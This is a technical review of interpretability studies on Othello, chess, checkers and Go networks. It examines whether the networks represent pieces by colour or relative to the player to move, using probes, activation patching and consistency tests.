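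The experimenters then deleted the neurons that responded to one pattern for a square. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. With the 16 central squares excluded, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the neurons' own pattern and 0.76% of positions with a different one. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of identifying it.

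These trees reveal less about how the network works out ownership. The well-explained neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, which mostly use the board to pick legal moves, and the method doesn't cover the circuits that pass information about flips between positions. A tree of four questions also can't express a capture along a long line. And since the trees were never given black and white as inputs, their success shows that relative rules describe many neurons well, but not that they do better than rules about colour. A fair comparison would fit a second set of trees with the black-and-white board and the side to move as inputs.

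Cao and colleagues replaced one move in each game with an illegal one, then trained linear probes on the activations at that move. A probe that classified moves as legal or illegal was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also had to identify the kind of violation was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was weakest on moves to occupied squares, even though occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute. One reason may be that the square is occupied after the move whether or not the move was legal, so the activations have to preserve what was there before.

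The same work found that illegal moves tend to change the activations less than legal ones do. A detector based on the size of that change ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time. So the activations carry traces of broken rules, including the rule about moving in turn. The work does not identify which heads or neurons produce these traces, and it leaves for later whether the network's predictions depend on them.

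### When a player has to pass

All of this works only if a move's distance back shows who made it, and after a pass it no longer does. Suppose Black makes move 51, White has no legal reply, and Black also makes move 52. White is now to move. A head that reads moves an odd number of steps back would count move 51 as White's, although Black made it. Every earlier move would also be in the wrong group, and only move 52 would be in the right one.

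When passes are unmarked, as in Cao and colleagues' game records, the network gets no direct signal that a player has passed. Baldwin's description of the training games is less clear. Baldwin includes a token for passing but also says that passes make it unsafe to infer the next player from the sequence's length, which would be true only if the games left passes out.

A pass happens when a player has no legal move, which can't be predicted from the move number. The network therefore has to compute most of the board before it can tell whose turn it is. It might start by labelling discs "mine" or "yours" according to parity, then reverse the labels in later layers. Or it might keep those labels and predict moves for "yours" instead of "mine".

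Studies handle passes differently when they label the board. Nanda's first probes used only games without a pass. Nanda and colleagues later set "mine" by whether the timestep is odd or even, and Hazineh and colleagues describe the player as alternating with the length of the sequence. Baldwin's labels, like those of Cao and colleagues, follow the player who actually moved. In their work on illegal moves, Cao and colleagues also skipped positions where the player due to move had to pass, so their out-of-turn moves don't test passes.

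Nanda and colleagues were puzzled that their probes became less accurate near the end of the game. They suggest that the network's late-game shortcut either makes a complete board unnecessary or compensates for its trouble computing one. If their test games included passes, the choice of labels could also explain the drop. Passes mostly happen late, and after one pass the odd-even labels would be wrong for every disc, so a probe could lose accuracy even if the network had the right board.

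None of these studies gives a separate score for positions after a pass, so none directly measures whether the network's labels follow parity or the actual mover. Baldwin's probe for the next player was more than 99% accurate, but parity alone would also give that result if fewer than 1% of positions came after an odd number of passes. Baldwin says only that passes appear "occasionally" in random games.

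The board probes that Cao and colleagues trained offer a rough test of whether the network tracks the actual mover or simply switches players after each move. Their linear probe was 99.4% accurate with labels based on the actual mover, and it covered 58 positions from every game, including those after passes. If the network simply switched players, this probe would misread every disc after an odd number of passes. Discs cover about 85% of the board late in a game, so if such positions made up even 1% of the total, these errors alone would exceed the 0.6% of squares that the probe got wrong. If the positions are more common than that, the network must usually follow the actual mover. Replaying the games would show how common they are.

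The network's legal play is weak evidence for the same conclusion. A player who has to pass has no legal moves, so a network that kept predicting moves for that player would keep making illegal predictions. Othello-GPT's first choice is rarely illegal. But near the end of a game, most empty squares may be legal for whichever player is to move, so the network could often choose a legal move without identifying the player.

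When Baldwin edited the encoded turn, the network rebuilt most of the board for the other player, even if the edit came after layer 3. The edits worked poorly in the first several moves of a game but consistently later on. The rebuilding may occur because the attention heads use the encoded turn to select which moves to attend to, so changing it makes later heads attend to the other player's moves. If so, a network that had detected a pass could correct its labels through the same mechanism.

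A direct test would take little work. An experimenter could collect positions after exactly one pass and score the existing probes twice, once with labels based on parity and once with labels based on the actual mover. The two sets of labels disagree on every disc, so a few hundred positions should be enough. Scoring each layer separately would also show whether the network starts with parity and switches once it has detected the pass.

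## Do chess models trained on move lists use the same code?

Studies of chess networks appear to conflict on this question. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, built accurate linear probes for networks trained on chess games and treated the code as mine or yours, as in Othello-GPT. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a single linear probe to read whether pieces were white or black from similar networks, which should work badly if a network stores only whether each piece is mine or yours. The results are easier to reconcile than they seem because Karvonen's best probes would have scored the same under either code.

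### One probe for White's turns and another for Black's

The Othello network trained on human games seemed to model the board poorly, and Karvonen suspected that it had seen too few games. Karvonen trained chess networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times the number of human games available for Othello. The networks receive a game in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, and predict the next character. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting (about 1300 Elo).

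A probe for each square classified it as empty or as one of six piece types belonging to either player, which makes 13 labels. Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move. On 10,000 new games, the best probes got 99.6% of squares right for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one. Probes on untrained networks got about 75%.

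In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen reports that mine-or-yours probes were 98.0% to 99.2% accurate, depending on the network, while a probe trained on black or white at every move was 86% accurate. Karvonen concluded that the network encodes pieces as "my / their", and guessed that it learns one "program" for predicting moves and reuses it for both players.

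However, the two kinds of probe covered different positions. On White's turns, "mine" always means white and "yours" always means black, while on Black's turns the meanings are reversed. Renaming the labels on Karvonen's probes for White's turns would therefore not have changed the training examples or the score. The 99.6% shows that a linear probe can find the pieces when it covers only one player's turns, as Nanda's first Othello probes did. Nanda then applied the probe from one player's turns to the other's, which distinguishes the two codes, but Karvonen reports no such test.

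| | White or black | Mine or yours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probes for each player's turns | same as mine or yours | 98.0% to 99.6% |
| One probe for both players' turns | 86% | not reported |

The missing score would show whether ownership has the same directions on both players' turns. The 86% is still some evidence against a purely absolute code, because if the network stored colour the same way on every turn, one probe should have done about as well as two. But the post doesn't give the network or layer for that probe. The probe may also have scored lower because Karvonen read the activations at the full stop after the move number on White's turns and at a space on Black's. Activations can differ between those two characters even if the position is the same.

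The ambiguity also affects Karvonen's F1 scores for "my" and "opponent's" pieces. In the 8-layer network, the mover's pieces score higher for all six types, for example 0.997 against 0.980 for pawns. The network may track the mover's pieces more closely, but if the scores come only from White's turns, it could just as well be tracking white pieces more closely.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* has the same limit, because its chess boards all come from White's turns. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a small number of active features chosen from thousands. It found that the features usually concern the player to move, as in "my king is pinned", and left out Black's turns to avoid complications from this. Its high scores for reconstructing the board therefore don't support either code over the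 other.

### A single probe for white and black

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on six collections of chess games, using four training methods, to find out whether such networks can be forced into illegal moves. Each network has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The input gives a move by its start and end squares, such as e2e4, with one token per square.

Each network had one linear probe per square, with fixed labels for white and black pieces. The probe read the last layer at the token that completed each move, whether White or Black had moved. If a network used a relative code (mine or yours), these probes should fail. The table shows the results for the networks trained only to predict the next token. The last column counts squares that hold a piece or that the probe wrongly labels as holding one.

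| Training games | All squares right (%) | Occupied squares right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 96.4 | 88.6 |
| 16 million from Lichess | 97.0 | 91.8 |

These two columns also give a rough count of the pieces, because every mistake falls on a square that the last column includes. For the Lichess network, the probe gets 3.02% of the 64 squares wrong, or 1.93 squares. That is 8.18% of the squares in the last column, so the column covers about 24 squares on an average board. A probe that identified every empty square and every piece's type but guessed each piece's colour at random would get about 12 of those 24 squares wrong and score about 81%. Balogh and Jelasity's probe gets only about two wrong, so it identifies the colour of most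 pieces correctly on both players' turns.

Chance accuracy is too low a baseline for chess, however. White's pieces start at the bottom of the board and Black's at the top, so a probe can guess many colours from the square alone. For example, a king on g1 is nearly always white. A linear probe has separate weights for each square, so it can learn this pattern even from a network with a purely relative code.

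This makes Karvonen's 86% look surprisingly low. It amounts to nine wrong squares per board. If a board has about 24 pieces and all the mistakes were about colour, the probe got the colour right for only 15 of them, or 63%. Guessing that every piece in the lower half is white and every piece in the upper half is black is right for all 32 pieces at the start, and might well beat 63% over a whole game. The 86% may therefore reflect how that probe was trained, or where it read the network, as much as the network's code.

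Typical placement may also explain some of the 97%, but it seems unlikely to account for scores this high on its own. Balogh and Jelasity found that the probes got worse at identifying pieces later in the game, as one would expect if starting positions helped. But pieces should end up further from their usual squares in random games, and after training on 10 million of those, the probe still got 88.1% of occupied squares right. The paper reports no score for an untrained network, so I can't say how much placement contributes.

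Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks jointly with the probe, which rewarded the networks for making the colours readable. On the larger collections, those probes were almost perfect. This shows that a network can store colour linearly when trained to, but not that it would do so otherwise. The same applies to *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark in which networks are trained to output the colour and type of every piece, with the side to move as a separate label.

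A network can store both a piece's colour and whether it is mine or yours, so reading colour from its activations does not rule out a relative code. Balogh and Jelasity's result counts against the claim that chess networks store *only* ownership. They don't report how well a single probe would read mine and yours from the same activations, so the networks may store ownership as well.

### Colour labels that are also relative

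Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, also labelled pieces white and black. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, again with one token per square. The network gave legal moves 99.9% of the time. The table shows how many squares their linear probes got right after each layer.

| Layer | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
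|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares right (%) | 78 | 82 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 93 | 94 |

The apparent support for the absolute code from Davis and colleagues has the same problem as Karvonen's result. They rejected Othello's relative labels, arguing that White and Black follow very different strategies in chess. They trained separate probes for five phases of play: the start and end squares of White's move, the start and end squares of Black's, and promotions. The first four phases each belong to a single player, so within each, "white" and "mine" are either the same label or exact opposites. Only the promotion probe covers both players, and the paper doesn't report a separate score for it.

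### Why the scores are hard to compare

Davis and colleagues' probes had the easier task of covering only one phase each, yet they scored lower than Balogh and Jelasity's single probe. The scores evidently depend on more than the labels.

| | Karvonen | Balogh and Jelasity | Davis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token is | a character | a square or promotion piece | a square or promotion piece |
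| Layers | 8 or 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Numbers per vector | 512 | 768 | 768 |
| Training games | 16 million | up to 16 million | 94 million |
| Probes per square | one for each player's turns | one | one for each phase |
| Layer of the score | 6 of 8, or 12 of 16 | last | 6 to 8 of 12 |
| Squares right | 99.1% or 99.6% | 97.0% | 95% |

The probes' training data may explain the low score in the last column. Davis and colleagues had about 120,000 positions for each probe. They took activations from the last five tokens of each game, when the pieces are furthest from their starting squares. Balogh and Jelasity used every move of 50,000 games, or about 3.5 million positions at an average of 70 moves per Lichess game.

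Probe results also depend on the layer. Karvonen's probes were most accurate around three-quarters of the way through the network, while Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. A network could encode pieces as mine or yours in its middle layers and by colour in its last, so both findings could be correct for the layers studied. Balogh and Jelasity's probe might also have scored higher a few layers earlier.

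The notations give the networks different information. "Nf3" names the type of piece but not where it came from, and "g1f3" does the reverse. Karvonen's input also marks every White turn with a move number and a full stop. For the other two networks, the main clue to whose turn it is comes from the number of tokens so far. Each promotion adds an extra token, which makes a simple count wrong from then on, much as a pass does in Othello. Most of the illegal moves that Davis and colleagues examined came right after promotions, although they attribute this to the rarity of promotions, not to the count.

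Vector size might also matter, since 768 numbers leave more room than 512 for storing both colour and ownership. None of the three studies varies the notation or the vector size while keeping everything else fixed.

The sparse-autoencoder study gives the clearest measure of how much starting positions help. The first layer of Karvonen's network holds very little information about the board, and its features reconstructed the board with an F1 of only 0.01 when the score excluded pieces on their starting squares. Including those pieces raised the F1 to 0.52. For a linear probe on the sixth layer, excluding starting squares and empty squares lowered F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. Typical placement can therefore greatly raise the score of a poor readout, but it adds little to a good one. Since these scores come from White's turns, they don't show how much placement helps a probe that must tell colours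 apart on both players' turns.

*How High Is 0.6?* suggests a way to set a baseline for Balogh and Jelasity's probe. The baseline would be a classifier's accuracy at guessing a piece's colour from only its type, its square and the move number.

### Do the networks use the board that the probes find?

Karvonen tested this by deleting a piece. For example, when the network was about to move the pawn on c2, Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network should then play a move that is legal without the pawn. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit raised the 8-layer network's rate from 41.0% to 90.4%.

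The edit appears to make the network treat c2 as empty, rather than just discouraging moves from it. Only 85.4% of the edited 16-layer network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only with the piece gone. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving onto the vacated square. However, the edit also made the network's record of other pawns less distinct.

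Davis and colleagues measured how much probability the network gave to legal continuations across nearly 500,000 edits. After they removed a piece, 88.8% of the probability went to continuations that were legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% without the edit. Adding a random vector of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the direction of the edit mattered, not just its size.

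In one example, after e2e4 d7d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to White's e-pawn capturing on d5. Davis and colleagues then edited two black pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and the other from e7 to e5. This blocked White's e-pawn, and the network instead gave a 76% probability to moving the d-pawn. The result is better evidence than deleting the piece about to move, because a change to Black's pieces altered White's options in the right way.

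Balogh and Jelasity reach the opposite conclusion, that the board read by a probe has little causal role. They compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the error in predicting the next token, and the other is the direction that would most increase the probe's error about the board. If the two tasks relied on the same information, the directions should overlap. They were almost at right angles in all 24 networks, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034.

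An adversary also played White against the network. At each turn it chose the legal move that made the probe's board most wrong, which should lead to illegal replies if the network relies on that board. Against the Lichess network, this strategy drew an illegal reply in about 6% of games, while random moves did so in 10.7%. An adversary that looked directly for the move most likely to draw an illegal reply succeeded in about 39%. When misleading the probe did produce an illegal reply, that reply was legal on the probe's mistaken board only 19% of the time.

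The success rates are harder to interpret because they also count cases where the network wrongly predicts the end of the game. Most Lichess games end before checkmate or a forced draw, often by resignation. Illegal moves account for only 4.9 percentage points of the 10.7% for random moves.

The choice of layer may explain most of the disagreement. Karvonen also edited the 8-layer network at one layer at a time.

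| Layer edited | Legal on altered board (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

An edit at layer 5 works nearly as well as editing several layers, but an edit at layer 8 leaves the score close to the unedited 41.0%. The network has apparently finished using the board by the last layer, as Hazineh and colleagues suggested for Othello. Gradients at the last layer could then be at right angles even if the network had used the board to choose its move a few layers earlier. Repeating Balogh and Jelasity's comparison in the middle layers would show whether this explains the right angles.

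It would not explain everything, because the network trained jointly with a probe on Lichess games encoded the board almost perfectly at its last layer, yet the strongest adversary still succeeded against it in about 35% of games. A network with an accurate board at its last layer may not have used that board properly when computing its move.

Successful edits also need careful interpretation. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines Ruoss and colleagues' largest chess network, which receives the board directly. An edit along a direction for pinned pieces changed the network's evaluations, but control tests raised doubts about what the change meant.

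The chess edits show that the networks use information about the pieces but, like the probes, they don't show whether that information is absolute or relative. This is because Karvonen and Davis et al. took their vectors from probes for particular turns or phases. In Othello, by contrast, the same vector worked for a square whichever player was to move.

### Does any chess network turn the board around?

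To use a single program for both players, as Karvonen guesses it does, the network would have to mirror the board as well as relabel the pieces, because the two sides' pawns move in opposite directions. Engines such as *Chessformer* (2026) receive a board that their designers have already mirrored, but a network trained on move lists would have to mirror the board itself and then convert its move back to real coordinates.

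The sparse-autoencoder study contains one hint of a mine-or-yours code in chess models. A feature in Karvonen's network was active in a position with White to move and a black knight on e7, and in another with Black to move and a white knight on e2. In both cases the knight belongs to the opponent and stands one rank in front of their back rank. The researchers read this as a mirrored perspective. The two squares fit a top-to-bottom reflection of the board, which swaps e2 and e7, but not a 180-degree rotation, which would swap e2 and d7.

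This is one feature, which the researchers interpreted from the games that activated it most. They don't report how often it responds to the mover's own knights on those squares. If it responds to them equally often, it may just detect a knight on e2 or e7, regardless of whose turn it is.

Attention heads provide indirect evidence about relabelling, because their attention patterns show which moves a head reads but not what it writes about the pieces. *Decoding Chess Mastery*, by Davis and Sukthankar, analysed Toshniwal and colleagues' chess network on the first ten moves of 1,000 games. Of the network's 144 heads, 20 mainly read either the current player's earlier moves or the opponent's, much like the "mine" and "theirs" heads in Othello-GPT. Another head singles out White's earlier destination squares only when the network is predicting where a white piece will land. The network therefore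 seems to have some heads that follow the mover and at least one that treats the colours differently.

A fuller test would start with the score missing from Karvonen's comparison. An experimenter would train three probes on both players' turns: one with colour labels, one with mine-or-yours labels, and one with mine-or-yours labels on a board reflected whenever Black is to move. The experimenter would then apply a probe trained only on White's turns to Black's turns.

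Suppose it is Black's turn, White's king is on g1 and Black's is on e8. The White-trained probe's "my king" direction for e8 should respond if the model encodes pieces as mine or yours, and the one for g1 should respond if it encodes them as black or white.

| Network's code | Direction that should respond |
|---|---|
| Absolute | my king on g1 |
| Relative, board not turned | my king on e8 |
| Relative, board reflected top to bottom | my king on e1 |
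| Relative, board rotated by a half-turn | my king on d1 |

If none of them responds reliably, the network may use unrelated directions on the two players' turns. The network could also store more than one version of the board, and then several might respond.

Kings would make a poor test, though they illustrate the predictions well. White's king almost never reaches e8, so a probe trained on White's turns would have hardly any examples of it there. Knights, rooks and queens in the middle of the board would work better, as would a network trained on random games, where pieces visit more squares. The test should also leave out pieces on their starting squares. The starting position stays the same when the board is reflected and the colours are swapped, so a probe that had only learned where the pieces begin could appear to have found a mirrored board. Running the same test on an untrained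 network would show how much of the score came from this.

Balogh and Jelasity's networks would suit this test better than Karvonen's, because in their move lists both players' moves end in the same kind of token. If a probe trained on White's turns also worked on Black's, the next step could be to edit the network's activations. If the network uses a relative code that reflects the board for Black, then subtracting the probe's direction for "my knight on f3" on Black's turn should stop the network from moving Black's knight on f6.

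The same questions arise in checkers, which has fewer kinds of piece. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks on 22,607 human games and on 16 million random ones. They state that their labels are relative to the current player. On the 32 squares used in play, the best linear probes scored 86.6% for networks trained on human games and 87.2% for those trained on random ones, compared with about 76% for untrained networks. They don't say whether a single probe covered both players' turns, and they report no colour-labelled probe and no edits, so their scores don't show which code the networks use either.

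Ordinary checkers pieces move only forwards, so using one set of rules for both players would again require turning the board. It would have to be a half-turn, because reflecting the board top to bottom would put the pieces on squares that checkers doesn't use. The squares are numbered from 1 to 32, and a half-turn sends square n to 33 - n, so Black's opening move 11-15 becomes White's 22-18. If the network turns the board, a probe trained on Black's turns should find White's piece on 18 under the label "mine on 15".

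## What do chess and Go engines do with a board that is already flipped?

Leela Zero, Lc0 and AlphaZero receive the mover's pieces in one set of planes and the opponent's in another, so a linear probe could read "mine" and "yours" directly from the input. Finding these labels inside an engine therefore doesn't show that training tends to produce them rather than "black" and "white". Finding them in Othello-GPT is informative because its input, a list of moves, doesn't contain them.

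An absolute code for black and white would be surprising in an engine. The input gives each piece's owner and usually the turn, but not the piece's colour, which is the product of the two. A linear probe for colour should therefore fail on the input, as it does on Othello-GPT. If the probe worked at a later layer, the network would have multiplied owner by turn, partly undoing its designers' conversion from black and white to mine and yours.

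Researchers can also use engines to study features that no input plane contains, such as likely territory, threats and the opponent's next move. The network has to compute these, and could in principle do so from either player's viewpoint.

### Ladders in Leela Zero

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda mentions seeing the same "my" and "their" pattern in Haoxing Du's analysis of a Go network. In that analysis, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) writes that the network, Leela Zero, has no concept of black or white stones, only of its own and the opponent's. This premise follows from the input planes, and Du uses it to justify testing only boards with Black to move. Leela Zero is therefore not a second case of a network learning the relative code by itself.

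The study is about ladders. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture on every move and the defender escapes by one point each time, so the stones form a staircase across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the stones. But the defender can usually escape if another of their stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in the path.

Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that had a breaker and one that didn't. Without a breaker, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With one, it gave 3.4%. Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker while copying in some of the activations from the boards with one. The score for each such edit is

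(patched - no breaker) / (breaker - no breaker)

where each term is the log probability of the ladder move. A score of 100% means that the copied activations account for the whole difference.

The network has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each, and each channel is a board-shaped grid of numbers. Copying channel 118 in the first five blocks scored 79.9%, and the next best channel scored 15.7%. Copying channel 118 changed 1,805 numbers and lowered the typical probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The channel hardly changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder, so it tracks a possible ladder breaker rather than the ladder itself.

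In all these boards the breaker is white and belongs to the opponent. Swapping the colours and the turn would leave the 16 stone planes unchanged, so channel 118 should respond the same way, except for any influence from the two planes that mark the mover's colour. Testing another 50 pairs with White to move would have measured that influence.

The network handles direction differently. A ladder can run towards any of the four corners, and the rules treat all four alike, but the board is not rotated in the input to make them look alike. Leela Zero reads ladders about equally well in all four directions, using separate mechanisms. According to Du, each of the other directions seems to have a similar breaker channel early in the network. A Go network with absolute planes might likewise have built separate channels for Black's and White's ladders, but this is only a guess based on a different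 symmetry.

Du preferred Leela Zero to KataGo partly because KataGo receives hand-made features, including one for moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. A reader of the post describes a smaller Go network, trained only to predict human moves, in which one activation map looked like predicted territory. Territory would be useful for comparing the two codes because the network has to compute it, and could record it either as Black's and White's or as the mover's and the opponent's.

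An experimenter would have to withhold the relative code to find out which code a Go network would learn by itself, for example by training a transformer on lists of moves. Go would make a useful contrast with Othello because, unless someone passes, a stone's colour always follows from whether it was placed on an odd or even move, while its label as "mine" or "yours" reverses every turn.

### Chess features with an owner

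*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that AlphaZero's network acquires human chess knowledge as it trains. According to Du, the paper uses techniques such as linear probes to find where in the network a concept appears and when it forms.

Many chess concepts refer to one player's pieces. Whether the mover has both bishops depends only on the mover's bishop plane, but whether White has both bishops also depends on the colour plane, which determines whose bishops to count. The first kind of concept should therefore be easier to read with a linear probe, even if training favoured neither encoding.

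In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for features without choosing labels in advance. They took BT4, a 15-layer Lc0 network, and approximated each of its attention and MLP steps with 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. They guessed what some features meant and wrote a rule to test each guess. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active. Layer numbers start at 0.

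| Rule for the square | Layer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds an opponent's knight | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Holds one of the mover's pawns | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| An opponent's rook defends it along a rank | 0 | 99.3 | 23.8 |
| The opponent's queen threatens mate there | 1 | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| The mover's queen or rook can give check there | 13 | 64.5 | 75.2 |

The first two features only repeat an input plane. The other three describe things the network has to compute, and they still fit rules about the mover and the opponent. Lin and colleagues wrote their rules in those terms, so the scores don't compare the mine/yours code with the black/white code. But their positions came from ordinary Lichess games, where either player may be to move, so a rule such as "holds a black knight" would probably fit only about half of the first feature's activations.

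The network also uses these features. In one position, White could checkmate by moving the queen to h7, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. Lin and colleagues copied the activation of the rook-defence feature from g7 to h7, as if Black's rook defended that square too, and the mate's probability fell to 9.3%. Deleting the feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% the network gave when they removed the pawn from the board. Both edits come from a single position, but they show that the network's choice can depend heavily on whose piece a feature describes.

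### In whose frame are future moves?

During search, an engine plays out possible moves and gives the network each new position, flipped to the perspective of the player to move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that an Lc0 network also looks ahead without search, in a single pass over one position. The board isn't flipped during that pass, so the network could represent the opponent's reply from either player's perspective.

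Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 Lichess puzzles that the network solved and a much smaller network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4.

For each puzzle they made a second version with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one square's token with those from the changed version. After layer 10, doing this for the square where the *third* move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the changed square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with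 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

This shows that the network uses information about the mover's later move, but not whether it keeps the mover's perspective for the moves in between or flips the board for each imagined player, as the search does.

| Move in the example | Mover's view throughout | Board turned for each player |
|---|---|---|
| White's knight lands | g6 | g6 |
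| Black's pawn captures | g6 | g3 |
| White's rook lands | h4 | h4 |

The third move can't separate the two possibilities, because flipping the board twice restores it. Only the opponent's reply can, but in 83% of the puzzles it lands on the same square as the first move, so an effect there could come from either move. When the squares differed, Jenner and colleagues found no unusual effect on the reply's square. Its mirror image, g3 in the example, would normally be among the other squares, where even the largest effects were small. Copying activations therefore gives no strong sign of the reply on either square.

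The opponent's reply could still matter to the network. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the small network gave that reply a probability of at least 50%, so the replies are mostly obvious. They also point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look worse.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a landing square. Copying activations again showed little direct effect for the opponent's moves, but probes could decode those moves with high accuracy, even in puzzles where the first five moves all land on different squares. The opponent's second reply (move 4) was harder to decode than the mover's next move (move 5).

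Jenner and colleagues' probe scores each candidate square from that square's own activations, with the same weights for every square, so it can't easily find a reply on g6 if the network has stored it on g3. If Cruz's probes work the same way, their success suggests that the network stores the opponent's replies on the mover's board.

Lin and colleagues' features also suggest that BT4 keeps the mover's perspective when it considers a reply. One feature responds to mate threats by the opponent's queen, and another to checks by the mover's queen or rook. If the network switched to the opponent's side, the opponent's queen would become "mine" and could activate the same features as the mover's. This evidence is suggestive at most, because they don't report how often each feature responds to the other player's queen.

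Pawns would give a clearer test. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These pieces move the same way for both players, so one head could serve both. After Lc0 turns the board, the mover's pawns always move up and the opponent's move down. A network that keeps the mover's view has to handle both directions to foresee a pawn capture like the one on g6. An experimenter could look for heads that follow the opponent's pawn captures, disable them, and see whether the network gets worse at puzzles that depend on such a reply.

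The network solved all the puzzles discussed so far. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the analysis on 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The mover's later moves were still readable and still affected the probability of the right first move. The look-ahead results therefore don't depend on using only puzzles the network solves, but the same doubt remains about the frame of the reply.

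### What is left of black and white

A Go network needs the mover's colour to account for komi, but AlphaGo Zero's single colour plane also had an effect that its designers presumably didn't intend. A convolutional filter at the board's edge covers points beyond it, which count as 0. The plane is all 1s when Black is to move and all 0s when White is, so its values change at the edge only for Black. According to Du, this slightly favoured Black, and Leela Zero added a second plane with the values reversed to remove the difference. Du gives no figure for the size of the difference.

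In chess, colour should make no difference once the board is turned to face the player to move. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested this by reflecting middlegame positions from master games, swapping the colours and the turn, and comparing an engine's evaluations before and after. Evaluations range from -1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), and the table shows how often the two differed by more than a given amount. A search node is roughly one position examined.

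| Engine | Search nodes | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lc0 | 400 | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Stockfish with NNUE | 81,000 | 400,000 | 25.0% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Stockfish, hand-written evaluation | 81,000 | 100,000 | 25.8% | 14.8% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Stockfish, hand-written evaluation | 4,100,000 | 200,000 | 16.4% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

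Lc0 is almost perfectly consistent, with a difference above 0.05 in only about 1,600 of the 400,000 positions. This is mostly because its designers encoded the board so that the two inputs differ only in the colour plane when their histories match. The result also suggests that the plane has little effect on the evaluation. The few differences could come from the plane, the order in which the search tries moves, or small random variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. Running the network once on each position, without search, and changing only the colour plane would separate these causes.

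Stockfish's figures are surprising because its network also works with "mine" and "yours". Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with Lc0's, since Stockfish more readily reports a win or loss as certain, which inflates the differences. The search probably causes much of the remaining difference. With the same number of nodes, the network and the hand-written evaluation were inconsistent about equally often, although they judge positions very differently. With about 50 times as many nodes, the hand-written evaluation became more consistent. An engine can therefore evaluate a position and its colour-swapped twin differently even if its evaluation function treats both players alike.

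Lc0 did much worse on symmetries that its input doesn't remove. In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the result. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and applied seven rotations and reflections to each. Lc0's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them, about 50 times as often as for colour swaps. The comparison is harsh because it counts the largest of several differences for each position and uses positions unlike those in normal games. The result still fits the ladder study, where the network needed separate mechanisms for directions that its input represented differently.

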